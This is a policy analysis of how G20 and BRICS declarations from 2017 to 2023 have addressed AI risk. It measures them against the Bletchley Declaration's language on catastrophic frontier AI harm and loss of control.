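# Frontier AI risk in G20 and BRICS statements on artificial intelligence

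## How G20 and BRICS statements are made, and what would count as concern about frontier AI

The G20 and BRICS are groups of states whose leaders meet every year and issue a joint statement when they can agree on one. The G20 brings together the largest advanced and emerging economies. BRICS is named after its first five members (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) and presents itself as a forum for the Global South, a common term for developing countries. Both now regularly address artificial intelligence, though neither was founded to deal with technology. G20 leaders welcomed a set of non-binding AI Principles in 2019, and BRICS leaders adopted a separate statement on AI governance in July 2025.

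In G20 and BRICS statements, governments can treat AI as a matter of development and fair access, where the main worry is that poorer countries fall behind. They can also, in the same text, treat it as a possible source of severe harm, because the most capable systems might help someone attack a power grid or might escape human control. Judging how much of the worry about severe harm has entered these long documents depends on a few sentences, and reading those correctly takes some knowledge of how officials write them.

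### Members and chairs

The G20 began in 1999 as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors, and national leaders have also met since 2008. Its 21 members are 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. Five of the countries are in the Americas (Argentina, Brazil, Canada, Mexico and the United States) and four are in western Europe (France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom). The other ten are Russia, Türkiye, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan and South Korea. The African Union joined in 2023 and is the only member the group has ever added, according to the South African G20 Presidency's *G20@20 Review Final Report* (2025), which assesses the forum's first full cycle of chairs and draws on a survey of members.

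The size of BRICS is less clear because sources disagree on whether Saudi Arabia is a member. South Africa joined the four founders in 2011; Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) followed in 2024; and Indonesia joined in January 2025. The BRICS website that Brazil ran as chair refers to "ten countries" but lists eleven, including Saudi Arabia. India, the 2026 chair, also lists eleven on a government page, MY Bharat's *India's BRICS Presidency 2026*. Patrick and Hogan (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, count ten and describe Saudi Arabia as invited.

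On that count, seven countries belong to both groupings: Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Egypt and Ethiopia are represented indirectly in the G20 through the African Union, while Iran and the UAE are not represented.

| Year | G20 chair | BRICS chair |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Indonesia | China |
| 2023 | India | South Africa |
| 2024 | Brazil | Russia |
| 2025 | South Africa | Brazil |
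| 2026 | United States | India |

India, Brazil and South Africa each chaired both groupings and together held six of these ten presidencies. Similar phrases in a G20 text and a BRICS text may therefore come from the same foreign ministry rather than from two sets of countries reaching the same view independently. The American presidency's list for the Miami summit of 14 and 15 December 2026 leaves out South Africa and adds Poland, according to The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026). A full member may therefore be absent when leaders settle the wording.

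### From the first draft to the declaration

Neither the G20 nor BRICS has a founding treaty or a permanent secretariat. Both decide by consensus, which in BRICS means that any member can block a joint declaration (The Hitavada, *BRICS adopts New Delhi Declaration with consensus*, 2026). Their leaders' declarations bind members politically but not legally.

The G20 presidency, the country that chairs the group for the year, chooses the priorities and writes "issues notes". These set the agenda for the working groups and combine unfinished business with the new chair's additions. More than 100 technical meetings follow each year, according to *The G20*, an explainer from the South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA). Officials from the relevant ministries attend the working groups alongside guest countries and international organisations. The Digital Economy Working Group, which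 began as a task force in 2016, handles most of the work on AI.

The working groups often end their year with a meeting of ministers, who may adopt their own declaration. The sherpas, who are the leaders' personal representatives, then negotiate the text that the leaders adopt at the summit. The Global Summitry Project's *About the G20* describes this as one of their main jobs. A sentence about AI must therefore pass through technical experts, ministers and sherpas, any of whom may shorten it or make it vaguer. Several G20 members want to move technical matters from the leaders' declaration to the ministers' texts, so a ministerial declaration can be more specific about AI than the leaders' declaration of the same year.

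BRICS works in much the same way but has less institutional structure. The chair organises the year's work, the sherpas prepare decisions, and foreign ministers usually meet some months before the leaders.

This gives the chair a good deal of power over what the members discuss. The South African G20 Presidency noted that informality lets each chair tailor the agenda to domestic priorities. A "troika" of the past, present and next chairs is supposed to provide continuity, but fewer than half of the members surveyed thought it effective in following up past commitments. A topic can drop off the G20 agenda because the chair changed, even if every member's position stayed the same.

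When members cannot agree on a joint text, the chair may publish one in its own name, called a chair's statement. Brazil did this after BRICS foreign ministers met in Rio de Janeiro in April 2025. A footnote on the first page of the *Chair's Statement of the Meeting of Ministers of Foreign Affairs/International Relations* (2025) records that Egypt and Ethiopia objected to parts of paragraph 8, on reform of the United Nations Security Council. Brazil's foreign minister nonetheless spoke of "a consensus among all the countries", according to The Jakarta Post's *BRICS shows internal rifts as ministers fall short of joint statement* (2025), and that may well have been true of most of the document. A chair's statement is a sign that members disagreed about something, but the disagreement can be limited to a single paragraph, so a dispute over Security Council reform can lower the standing of an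 AI paragraph that nobody contested.

The same dispute shows how much a few words can matter. In 2023, when BRICS had five members, its leaders agreed wording that backed a larger UN role for Brazil, India and South Africa. Egypt and Ethiopia then joined and, as BusinessTech's *Trouble brewing among BRICS nations* (2025) reported, objected to the support for a permanent South African seat. Patrick and Razdan's *Brics impasse at UN* reports that in 2024 the dispute blocked a planned 52-paragraph statement in New York, the first time BRICS foreign ministers had parted without a joint text. Brazil's chair's statement of April 2025 named only Brazil and India as examples of countries with legitimate aspirations, and the objection remained. By July the drafters had found a compromise that a reader unfamiliar with the earlier versions would not notice. In BRICS's *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025),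 all members support the aspirations of developing countries, "including BRICS countries", and only China and Russia, as permanent members of the Security Council, back Brazil and India by name.

Diplomats call wording that members have already accepted "agreed language". Drafters reuse it because nobody has to negotiate it again, and a member who wants to change it has to explain why. As a result, declarations contain many sentences that open with "we reiterate" or "we recall", and some G20 members complained about this repetition in the 2025 review. A sentence carried over from the previous year is weak evidence of what governments care about now. Added or deleted sentences are better evidence, because somebody had to spend effort on the change.

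The choice of verb also matters. "Taking note of" a document means acknowledging that it exists, "welcoming" it means approving of it, and "endorsing" it means supporting it. "We commit to" is about the strongest wording either grouping uses.

The need for consensus also makes wording more general. In May 2026 India, as BRICS chair, had to issue a chair's statement because Iran and the UAE disagreed over the war in the Middle East. In September the leaders did reach a joint declaration, after talks that ran until 4 am. *BRICS reaches consensus on joint statement after marathon negotiations* (Jacob, 2026) quotes a source on Iran's fear that its complaint would be "subsumed into a generic formulation". That is roughly what happened. The compromise relied on broad principles and avoided blaming individual countries, according to The Pioneer's *BRICS reaches consensus on New Delhi declaration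 after West Asia differences* (2026). AI is a far less bitter subject, but the same pressure presumably applies, since a delegation is more likely to object to "loss of control over the most capable models" than to "risks".

### Frontier risk and the five questions

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and the systems built on them, so a frontier model of 2023 is an ordinary one by 2026. Frontier risk means the risk of severe, large-scale harm from frontier AI. Such harm can come from misuse (for example in cyberattacks or weapons), loss of human control, or failures of very capable systems.

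A statement that deals only with problems such as biased hiring software, lost jobs, invasions of privacy and unequal access to computing power does not express concern about frontier AI. These problems are serious, and governments have good reasons to include them in a declaration, but they are not frontier risks.

Five questions allow a comparison between texts of different length and origin. The answer to each can be yes, no or partly.

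1. *Does the text name any AI risk?* This is a low bar, and a passing mention of privacy clears it. The question mainly picks out texts that present AI purely as an opportunity.
2. *Does it name a frontier risk?* Here the wording has to identify a severe harm or a loss of human control. "Safe" and "trustworthy" are not enough, because those words apply just as well to a medical chatbot. A yes shows that every member could live with the phrase, though perhaps only one of them wanted it.
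3. *Does it single out the most capable models or their developers?* A yes shows that governments see a difference between these systems and AI in general. It does not show why. Complaints about the market power of a few companies single out much the same developers without any thought of catastrophe.
4. *Does it commit members to act on that risk?* The verbs decide this one. A promise in a declaration is evidence of intention only, and 35 per cent of the G20 members surveyed in 2025 thought the forum had been ineffective in carrying out what it had agreed.
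5. *Does it name a body, date or report for follow-up?* If so, outsiders have something to check later. The body may still have a mandate that barely touches severe risk.

A statement that expresses no concern about frontier AI is harder to interpret than one that does. One member may have struck out a sentence that all the others supported, or the chair may never have proposed one. Members may think that the United Nations or a specialised summit is a better place for the subject, or may simply want a shorter declaration (some G20 members have suggested a limit of five pages). The omission therefore does not prove that the members are indifferent. If it lasts for several years under several chairs, accidents of agenda become a less convincing explanation, but outsiders still could not distinguish shared indifference from a persistent veto by one or two members.

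### The Bletchley Declaration as a standard

In November 2023 the British government hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The attending governments agreed on a short text, which the UK government published as the *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration is a useful comparison for G20 and BRICS statements because it deals with frontier risk directly and several large members of both groupings accepted it.

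The statement names some AI risks, since the governments listed bias, privacy and deceptive content among the issues they needed to address.

The signatories also saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", arising from the most significant capabilities of frontier models. They mentioned intentional misuse and problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent", meaning systems that do not do what people want. They were especially concerned about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

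The declaration also singles out the most capable models, which it defines as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. Its definition is a little wider than the one above because it includes specialised systems with comparably harmful capabilities. The governments affirmed that developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which includes testing and evaluation.

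The signatories committed to act, but only in soft terms. They resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation on frontier risks and to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". They agreed on an agenda of shared scientific work and risk-based policies in each country, while recognising that national approaches may differ. They did not accept any limit on what anyone may build or any obligation to test a model before its release.

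The commitments to follow up are even weaker, but still enough to count as a yes. The governments looked forward to meeting again in 2024 and promised to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, but they created no permanent body and no duty to report.

The list of countries represented at the summit overlaps heavily with the G20 and partly with BRICS:

| Grouping | Listed in the declaration | Not listed |
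|---|---|---|
| G20 | Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Türkiye, United Kingdom, United States, European Union | Argentina, Mexico, Russia, South Africa, African Union |
| BRICS (members in 2026) | Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, UAE | Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran, Russia, South Africa |

The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that the countries attending "agreed to" the declaration, so "signed" is a slightly loose word. A country missing from the list did not necessarily reject the wording, since it may not have attended. Of the five countries that made up BRICS at the time, Brazil, China and India attended.

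The agreement was also more limited than the list suggests. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and AI companies backed the UK government's statement *Safety Testing* (2023). The group included ten G20 members, among them the United States, Japan and the European Union, but no BRICS members. Brazil, China and India had therefore accepted language on catastrophic harm but were not in the group that backed the statement on testing models.

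By November 2023, 16 of the G20's 21 members had accepted the phrase about catastrophic harm, so a sherpa who wanted such a sentence in a later G20 declaration could copy one that most members' governments had already approved. Unfamiliarity therefore does not explain its absence from a later declaration. Possible explanations include objections from the other five members, the chair's preferences, or a feeling that an economic forum is the wrong place for it.

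The comparison is somewhat unfair to the two groupings. Britain called the Bletchley summit specifically to discuss frontier AI, whereas a G20 or BRICS declaration also has to cover trade, debt, health and wars. The BRICS declaration of July 2025 has one full paragraph on AI, which is too little space to expect a definition of frontier models. But the Bletchley governments mentioned catastrophic harm in about a dozen words, in a text that also called for bridging the digital divide and helping developing countries build AI capacity.

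## First mentions of AI, 2017 to 2022

In 2017 BRICS leaders mentioned AI once, in a list of technologies. By 2022 they had given it a full paragraph listing their concerns, and the G20 had adopted its AI Principles. All of this happened before OpenAI released ChatGPT, two weeks after the November 2022 G20 summit. Much of the agreed language in later declarations nonetheless comes from these years.

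### A list of technologies in Xiamen

China hosted the BRICS summit in Xiamen in September 2017. BRICS's *Xiamen Declaration* (2017) mentions AI in only one of its 71 paragraphs, paragraph 13, on industrial cooperation. In that paragraph, the five leaders promised more joint research on the Internet of Things, cloud computing, big data, data analytics, nanotechnology, AI and 5G. They also wanted better digital infrastructure and connectivity. The declaration does not connect AI with any risk.

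They did have concerns about technology in general. In the same paragraph they supported international rules for data protection and network security, and elsewhere they discussed changes in the labour market and the use of digital tools by terrorists and criminals. Governments later raised all of these concerns about AI, but in 2017 AI appeared only as one of seven promising fields.

### The G20 AI Principles of 2019

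The G20 took up the risks of AI two years later, under Japan's presidency. Its trade and digital economy ministers met in Tsukuba on 8 and 9 June 2019 and attached the G20 AI Principles to their joint statement, the *Ministerial Statement on Trade and Digital Economy* (2019). They drew the text from a Recommendation by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD had adopted it on 22 May, according to Informa Connect's *OECD Recommendation and G20 Ministerial Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). G20 leaders welcomed the principles at their Osaka summit later in June.

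None of the five BRICS countries belonged to the OECD, but all five were in the G20, and through it they accepted principles that came from the OECD. The principles include respect for "democratic values", a phrase that China, Russia and Saudi Arabia would have had reason to resist in a binding text. The ministers called the principles non-binding, which presumably made them easier to accept.

The first half of the text consists of five values. Most of them apply to "AI actors", meaning those who build, deploy or operate AI systems.

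| Value | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | AI that benefits people and the planet and reduces inequality |
| Human-centred values and fairness | Respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, with safeguards such as "capacity for human determination" |
| Transparency and explainability | Telling people when they are dealing with AI, and letting those it harms challenge the outcome |
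| Robustness, security and safety | Systems that work properly and pose no unreasonable safety risk |
| Accountability | Actors who answer for how their systems work and for respecting the other values |

The second half has five recommendations for governments, which are to invest in research, build up the data and infrastructure that AI needs, create policies that help AI move from the laboratory into use, prepare workers for changes in the labour market, and cooperate internationally. The first three are mostly about getting more AI built and used. The G20 gave this half a lower status, since it "supports" the values but only "takes note of" the recommendations.

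The principle on robustness, security and safety comes closest to frontier risk. It has three parts:

- Systems should work appropriately throughout their life, in normal use, in foreseeable use or misuse, and in other adverse conditions.
- AI actors should keep track of the data, processes and decisions behind a system, so that somebody can later analyse why it produced a given result.
- They should manage risks continuously at every phase, including risks to privacy, digital security and safety, and the risk of bias.

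The words "foreseeable use or misuse" in the first part could be read to cover frontier risks, such as people using a model to plan a cyberattack, if the developer can foresee them. But the principle resembles the rules for cars or medical devices, where the maker has to prevent unreasonable danger to users and bystanders. The ministers did not say what would make a risk unreasonable or ask for more care as systems become more capable, so the same sentence covers a spam filter and a powerful general-purpose model. The phrase about human determination touches on control, but it appears under fairness and applies only where "appropriate to the context".

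The OECD revised its own version of the principles in May 2024, in response to general-purpose and generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content). Under the most relevant addition, people should be able to override, repair or safely take out of service AI systems that risk causing undue harm or behave in undesired ways. The OECD also added language on deliberate misuse, human oversight, false information and environmental sustainability, and moved traceability and risk management to the principle on accountability.

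The provision on overriding a system brings the OECD text closer to the Bletchley governments' worry about control, because it recognizes that a system may not do what its operators want. It still applies to AI in general, without singling out the most capable models. The revision also did not automatically change the G20's principles, which are a separate text from 2019. Read literally, a G20 statement that reaffirms "the G20 AI Principles" without mentioning the revision reaffirms a version without this provision.

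### How the G20 repeated the principles

Saudi Arabia chaired the G20 in 2020, and its digital ministers met by video in July. According to the text in Eye of Riyadh's *G20 Digital Economy Ministers agree to realize digital technologies*, they supported both halves of the G20's AI principles, including the recommendations that the G20 had only noted a year earlier. Each member also committed to advance the principles "in accordance with national priorities". This wording is stronger than in 2019, but the qualification lets each government decide what the commitment means.

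The ministers added a list of national policies as examples. Digital Watch's *G20 Digital Ministers reiterate commitment to promoting human-centred AI* describes the list as covering areas from the recommendations to governments, such as research investment, the digital ecosystem and the policy environment. The examples therefore show how members were promoting AI more than how they were making it safe. Leaders took note of the list at the Riyadh summit that November.

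In July 2020, the ministers wrote that AI could affect "the functioning of critical systems", alongside work, security, trust and human rights. The mention of critical systems points towards larger harms, since a failure in a power grid or payment system could be severe. But the ministers did not describe such a failure, and the "potential impacts" they wrote about could be good or bad.

Under Italy's presidency in 2021, G20 digital ministers reaffirmed the principles and discussed how small firms and start-ups could adopt AI. Indonesia's digital agenda in 2022 centred on connectivity, digital skills and cross-border data flows. By then the wording of the principles was already agreed, so its repetition is little evidence of how much any government cared about them.

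### "Singularity" in the Beijing Declaration

BRICS leaders went further in June 2022, at a summit that China chaired. Paragraph 57 of their *Beijing Declaration* (2022) begins with the benefits of AI for sustainable development and supports information exchange and technical cooperation. The leaders then express concern about risks and ethical dilemmas, "such as privacy, manipulation, bias, human-robot interaction, employment, effects and singularity among others".

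The singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines become more intelligent than people and improve so fast that humans can no longer predict or control what happens. That makes it an extreme frontier risk. Russia and South Africa, which are not on the Bletchley list, had accepted a reference to loss of control, though of a more speculative kind, before the Bletchley governments agreed their language on catastrophic harm in November 2023.

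A drafter probably borrowed the BRICS list, directly or through another document, from the philosopher Vincent Müller's 2020 entry on the ethics of AI in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, so the list is weak evidence that BRICS leaders were ahead of everyone else. It closely follows the entry's order of topics. Müller's introduction goes through privacy, manipulation, opacity, bias, human-robot interaction, employment and "the effects of autonomy", and ends its list of themes with the singularity. The BRICS list has only "effects", which makes no sense on its own, probably because "of autonomy" was left out in copying.

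The leaders may not have been the first in BRICS to use the word "singularity". Meeting under a Chinese chair, they recalled a declaration by their communications ministers, who had met under an Indian chair. The document list on India's BRICS website dates that declaration to 22 October 2021. Indian Bureaucracy's *Devusinh Chauhan chairs 7th Meeting of BRICS Communications Ministers* reports that the ministers were concerned about the "risks and ethical dilemmas" of AI and encouraged members to work together on them. The leaders' sentences are so similar that they very likely came from the ministers' text, and "singularity" may have come from it too.

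The word still means something, since any of the five governments could have struck it out. But nobody explained what the concern was, and the paragraph is in the declaration's section on development goals. The section on peace and security covers cybercrime, network security and biological weapons but does not mention AI. A government that seriously feared losing control of AI would probably have wanted to mention it there.

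In response, the leaders only encouraged members to share best practices and conduct a "comparative study" that might lead to a common approach to governing AI. They did not say who would write the study or when. They made no distinction in the request between the singularity and privacy or bias, and in the same sentence they called for "facilitating the development of AI".

Progress was then slow. At the Johannesburg summit in August 2023, President Xi Jinping spoke of a BRICS study group on AI (Moyo, 2023, *BRICS bloc commits to secure, equitable artificial intelligence*). In September 2024, more than two years after the leaders had asked for a study, members were still discussing the group's draft terms of reference, and ministers urged it to "start work immediately" (BRICS, 2024, *Declaration of the 10th BRICS Communications Ministers Meeting*).

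The same ministers repeated the list of concerns, adding generative AI, writing "effects of autonomy" in full and keeping "singularity". Somebody had evidently revisited the list, either to correct it or to copy it from a more complete original, and left the term in. BRICS had gained new members by then, so more governments had allowed the term. The ministers still did not explain "singularity" or ask for any work on it.

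*Balancing Development and Digital Harms* (Chandola and Patil, 2025), a brief for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, describes BRICS cooperation on responsible AI as being at a "nascent stage". China had proposed a centre for AI development and Russia had presented its national code of ethics, but BRICS as a whole had adopted neither. The brief's summary of the risks in the Beijing Declaration mentions bias and manipulation but omits the singularity. Even specialists in the BRICS digital agenda seem not to have considered the word an important part of the text.

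### What AI risk meant before ChatGPT

Apart from that one word, governments in these years had a fairly consistent idea of what could go wrong. The G20 ministers of 2019 worried about jobs, privacy, security and ethics. They also worried that some countries and people would have too little AI, because of new digital divides and a shortage of AI skills and capacity. The European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, emphasised trust, transparency, accountability and privacy in its statement around the same summit. The BRICS list of 2022 adds manipulation and bias.

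These concerns fitted the AI systems that officials knew. Software that ranks job applicants, recognises faces or recommends videos does one kind of task, and the harm depends mainly on who uses it and on whom. Sensible responses include protecting personal data, checking decisions for bias and retraining workers. Severe misuse hardly came up. In a separate chapter on digital security, the 2019 ministers named the Internet of Things, but not AI, as a technology that made the subject more urgent.

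The older vocabulary is still useful for the problems it was made for, but readers cannot infer from its use in a later declaration whether the members had thought about more capable systems.

Later, in 2024, BRICS ministers listed concerns about AI that included privacy, information manipulation, algorithmic bias and unemployment. The BRICS leaders' statement on AI governance of July 2025 again covered the right to privacy and included a paragraph on artificial general intelligence. ITWeb Africa reported that the statement also included concerns about algorithmic bias. The terms "human-centred" and "trustworthy" came from the G20 and were broad enough for governments with very different ideas about AI to accept.

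### The 2019 and 2022 texts against the five questions

Whether the Beijing text names a frontier risk is the hardest question to settle, and "partly" is the fairest answer. The text uses the word "singularity", which refers to a loss of human control, but does not explain it. The G20 Principles contain nothing comparable, because their phrase "unreasonable safety risk" could describe almost any product.

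| Question | G20 AI Principles and ministers' statement, 2019 | BRICS Beijing Declaration, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Any AI risk? | Yes: jobs, privacy, security, bias and digital divides | Yes: privacy, manipulation, bias and employment, among others |
| 2. A frontier risk? | No: only general language on safety and misuse | Partly: "singularity", without explanation |
| 3. The most capable models or their developers? | No: the same principles apply to all AI | No |
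| 4. A commitment to act on frontier risk? | No: the ministers committed only to a "human-centered approach" | No: the leaders "encourage" members to work together on AI concerns in general |
| 5. A body, date or report for follow-up? | Partly: members share information through an online collection of digital policies, with no deadline or report | Partly: a comparative study, with no author or date |

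## 2023: India's G20 declaration and the BRICS study group on AI

BRICS leaders met in Johannesburg in August 2023 and G20 leaders met in New Delhi in September, each group's first regular summit since the release of ChatGPT. By then, severe risk from AI was already a common political topic. In May, G7 leaders had expressed concern about AI and started a "Hiroshima Process" to discuss how to govern it (Bloomberg, *G-20 Broadens Debate on AI Risks and Mulls Global Oversight*, 2023). Hundreds of AI developers and academics had also called for action to "mitigate the risk of extinction from AI" (quoted in ANSA, 2023). The BRICS declaration did not mention AI. The G20 declaration included a paragraph on AI that covered safety and human oversight but named no severe harm.

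### A declaration without AI in Johannesburg

BRICS's *Johannesburg II Declaration* (2023) does not mention AI in any of its 94 paragraphs. A year earlier, the same five governments had devoted a full paragraph to AI, listed their concerns and asked for a comparative study, which the 2023 declaration does not follow up on.

The leaders covered tourism, traditional medicine and the BRICS Games, so lack of space does not explain this omission. They also addressed several subjects close to AI. They expressed concern about the "criminal misuse" of information and communication technologies, backed the UN's work on the security of those technologies, and welcomed a new BRICS working group on the digital economy. In the paragraph on disarmament, they called for a binding protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, with a way to verify compliance. They did not link biotechnology to frontier AI.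 Two months later, the Bletchley governments named biotechnology as an area where frontier AI especially worried them.

The paragraph's omission may have been unintentional. The chair had passed from China to South Africa, which may have started from a different draft. South Africa's summit focused on Africa and on enlarging the group, and the leaders invited six countries to join. BRICS communications ministers returned to the earlier list of AI concerns in 2024, including "singularity", so the members had probably not rejected it. Still, the omission suggests that none of the five governments thought the paragraph important enough to insist on.

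### The study group Xi Jinping announced

In his speech, *Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping President of the People's Republic of China*, Xi (2023) told the summit that BRICS countries had agreed to launch an AI study group "at an early date". The group would belong to the BRICS Institute of Future Networks, which dates from 2016 according to ITWeb, a South African technology site.

Xi said little about what the group would do, beyond wanting it to "play its full role". He said the BRICS countries should exchange information, cooperate on technology, "jointly fend off risks", and develop governance frameworks and standards with broad support. The aim was to make AI "more secure, reliable, controllable and equitable".

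In the official English text of Xi's speech, the BRICS countries have agreed only to launch the study group, and governance frameworks are something "we need to" develop. News reports made the plan sound more definite. Xinhua's *Xi says BRICS countries agree to launch AI study group* (2023) has the countries agreeing to develop the frameworks, and TechCabal, an African technology site, described a group that would establish and monitor them. The BRICS leaders' declaration records neither the group nor the frameworks. Communications ministers may have agreed on the group earlier, in which case the leaders did not need to repeat it.

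It is also unclear which risks Xi had in mind. eNCA's *2023 BRICS Summit* (2023) quotes him as saying that AI "harbours risks and challenges". The official English text does not include this phrase, and neither version gives an example. "Controllable" might mean that people keep control of very capable systems, that a state can regulate the technology, or that it does not depend on foreign suppliers.

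Xi spoke about AI under political and security cooperation, just after discussing the war in Ukraine and other conflicts, whereas the 2022 declaration had dealt with it under development. This suggests that he, at least, was willing to present AI to BRICS as a security matter. But the study group started slowly. TechCabal reported that its timetable would follow later, and members were still discussing its draft terms of reference in September 2024, so it had no agreed mandate for at least its first year.

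### What the digital ministers prepared for New Delhi

The BRICS leaders also wanted the G20 presidencies of India (2023), Brazil (2024) and South Africa (2025) to strengthen "the voice of the global South" on the G20's agenda. One of India's six priorities for its year was technological transformation, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2023).

In practice this mainly meant digital public infrastructure, or DPI. These are shared systems, such as a digital identity, a payment network or a way for people to consent to sharing their data, on which governments and companies can build services. India had built such systems at home and wanted other developing countries to have them.

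G20 digital ministers met in Bengaluru on 19 August. The three themes of the G20's *Outcome Document and Chair's Statement* (2023) are digital public infrastructure (DPI), security in the digital economy, and digital skills. The ministers made no commitment on AI but welcomed Brazil's plan to work on it the following year. In an annex on training, they noted that automation and AI could destroy some jobs and change others. The annexed framework for DPI also contains a warning about "erroneous algorithmic bias".

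The ministers could naturally have addressed AI under the security theme. They recognised that a breach at one layer of the digital economy might disrupt the whole of it, and they endorsed principles for businesses that include protecting essential services. People who worry about AI-assisted cyberattacks fear the same kinds of harm, but the ministers attributed them to digital technology in general.

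The G20's usual order was reversed on AI in 2023. The digital ministers left the subject to Brazil at their Bengaluru meeting, but three weeks later the leaders adopted a whole paragraph on it. The sherpas must have negotiated most of that paragraph separately from the ministers.

### The AI paragraph in the New Delhi declaration

The G20's *New Delhi Leaders' Declaration* (2023) has 83 paragraphs. Paragraph 61, under the heading "Harnessing Artificial Intelligence (AI) Responsibly for Good and for All", is about 160 words long. The leaders first say that the rapid progress of AI "promises prosperity" and a larger digital economy. They then say they want to use AI for the public good while protecting "people's rights and safety".

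The declaration then lists eleven issues that "must be addressed" if AI is to be responsible. Six of them mostly concern how AI treats people: fairness, biases, ethics, human rights, privacy and data protection. The others are safety, regulation, accountability, "appropriate human oversight", and transparency and explainability. Their order in the declaration probably means little, since nothing in the text suggests a ranking and privacy, which governments had been discussing for years, is near the end. More importantly, each issue gets only a word or a short phrase, which leaves "safety" as vague as it was in 2019. The leaders also did not say who must address these issues.

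Most of the list restates the G20 AI Principles of 2019. Human oversight is a somewhat stronger idea than the "capacity for human determination" in those principles, and the list included it eight months before the OECD added similar language to its own version. The idea predates ChatGPT. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, had included human oversight in its 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, which the digital ministers cited in a footnote.

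The leaders' central promise was to "promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI", which a government could fulfil by attending a conference. Researchers at the University of Toronto chose this promise as the AI commitment to monitor for the G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024).

Three more specific points follow:

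- The leaders reaffirmed the 2019 principles and said they would try to share information on ways of using AI in the digital economy. They did not mention sharing information about accidents or dangerous capabilities.
- They promised a "pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach".
- They promised to promote responsible AI for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

The second point best shows how the members balanced benefits against risks. It describes a "regulatory/governance" approach that "maximizes the benefits" of AI and "takes into account" the risks of using it. This wording is much stronger on benefits than on risks. It also covers only risks from *using* AI, which fits misuse better than a system that escapes its operators' control. The slash in "regulatory/governance" looks like a compromise between members that wanted laws and those that preferred something looser.

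The British government had also used the term "pro-innovation" in the title of a policy paper on AI regulation in March 2023, a few months before it hosted the Bletchley summit, so the term was not specific to India or developing countries. A government could therefore favour a pro-innovation approach and still worry about frontier risk.

### Digital public infrastructure and crypto-assets in the same chapter

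The AI paragraph is the last in a chapter called "Technological Transformation and Digital Public Infrastructure". The chapter begins with digital public infrastructure (DPI), on which the leaders were far more concrete than on AI. They welcomed a voluntary framework for building DPI and India's plan for an online repository of DPI systems. They also took note of India's proposal for a "One Future Alliance" to help poorer countries with money and expertise. The declaration mentions AI twice elsewhere in passing, once as a way to help meet the development goals and once as a change that teachers need to keep up with.

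This fits a forum that treats technology mainly as a means of development, but the paragraph on crypto-assets in the same chapter does not. In that paragraph, the leaders promised to "closely monitor the risks" of fast-paced developments. They endorsed recommendations by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, and asked it to promote their consistent use worldwide. They also welcomed a roadmap for further policy and said finance ministers would discuss it that October.

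The leaders named the risks, a body, a document and a date for crypto-assets, but promised only further discussions on AI. They treated rapid change as a reason for vigilance about crypto-assets and as a promise of prosperity from AI. The obvious explanation is that the G20, which has its origins in finance, could give the crypto work to an existing body with expert staff, while no comparable body existed for AI. Still, the contrast shows that G20 leaders can write specifically about a risky technology when somebody has done the preparation.

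### What leaders said about AI at the two G20 meetings

Leaders discussed AI on 10 September, in a session on the future. The declaration is dated 9 September, so their discussion could not have changed it.

In PMIndia's *PM's Statement at G20 Summit Session 3*, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, proposed going beyond the 2019 principles with a framework for "Responsible Human-Centric AI governance". He wanted all countries to benefit from AI in development, work and research. He then named cybersecurity and cryptocurrency, but not AI, as "burning problems", and asked for global standards on cryptocurrency modelled on the international rules for banks.

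In *Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20*, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen (2023) put more weight on the dangers. She said that even the makers of AI were asking politicians to regulate it. She proposed a global framework against "systemic societal risks" and a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. According to Bloomberg, Christian Lindner, then Germany's finance minister, told reporters that work on common ethical rules for AI was only starting and would deepen the following year.

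Modi spoke about AI again on 22 November, when he chaired an online G20 summit three weeks after Bletchley. This time he noted "growing concern about the negative use of A.I" and called for work on global regulation, according to PMIndia. He told the G20 leaders that AI should "reach the people" and be safe for society. He named one danger, deepfakes, which are convincing fake images, audio or video. Five days earlier, he had warned an audience in New Delhi that deepfakes could cause "turmoil and unrest in society", according to ThePrint, an Indian news site.

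He reported faster progress on DPI. The repository the leaders had welcomed in September already held more than 50 systems from 16 countries, and India was putting $25 million into a proposed fund to help developing countries adopt them.

### Whether the forum shaped the wording

Sixteen G20 members accepted both the New Delhi declaration and the Bletchley Declaration, which were issued less than eight weeks apart. The Bletchley Declaration directly addresses catastrophic harm, which the New Delhi declaration does not mention. Since the same governments accepted both texts, the forum may influence what governments write more than their own views do.

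A comparison of the wording supports part of this argument. The drafters of the Bletchley text, which the UK government published, evidently had the New Delhi declaration in front of them:

| Subject | New Delhi, 9 September 2023 | Bletchley, 1 November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| General issues | Eleven, from human rights to data protection | The same eleven in the same order, with "biases" changed to "bias mitigation" |
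| Regulation | "Pro-innovation", weighing benefits and risks | Almost the same phrase, with "proportionate" added and "the use of" removed before "AI" |
| Severe harm | Not mentioned | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Most capable models | Not mentioned | A definition, and a special responsibility for their developers |
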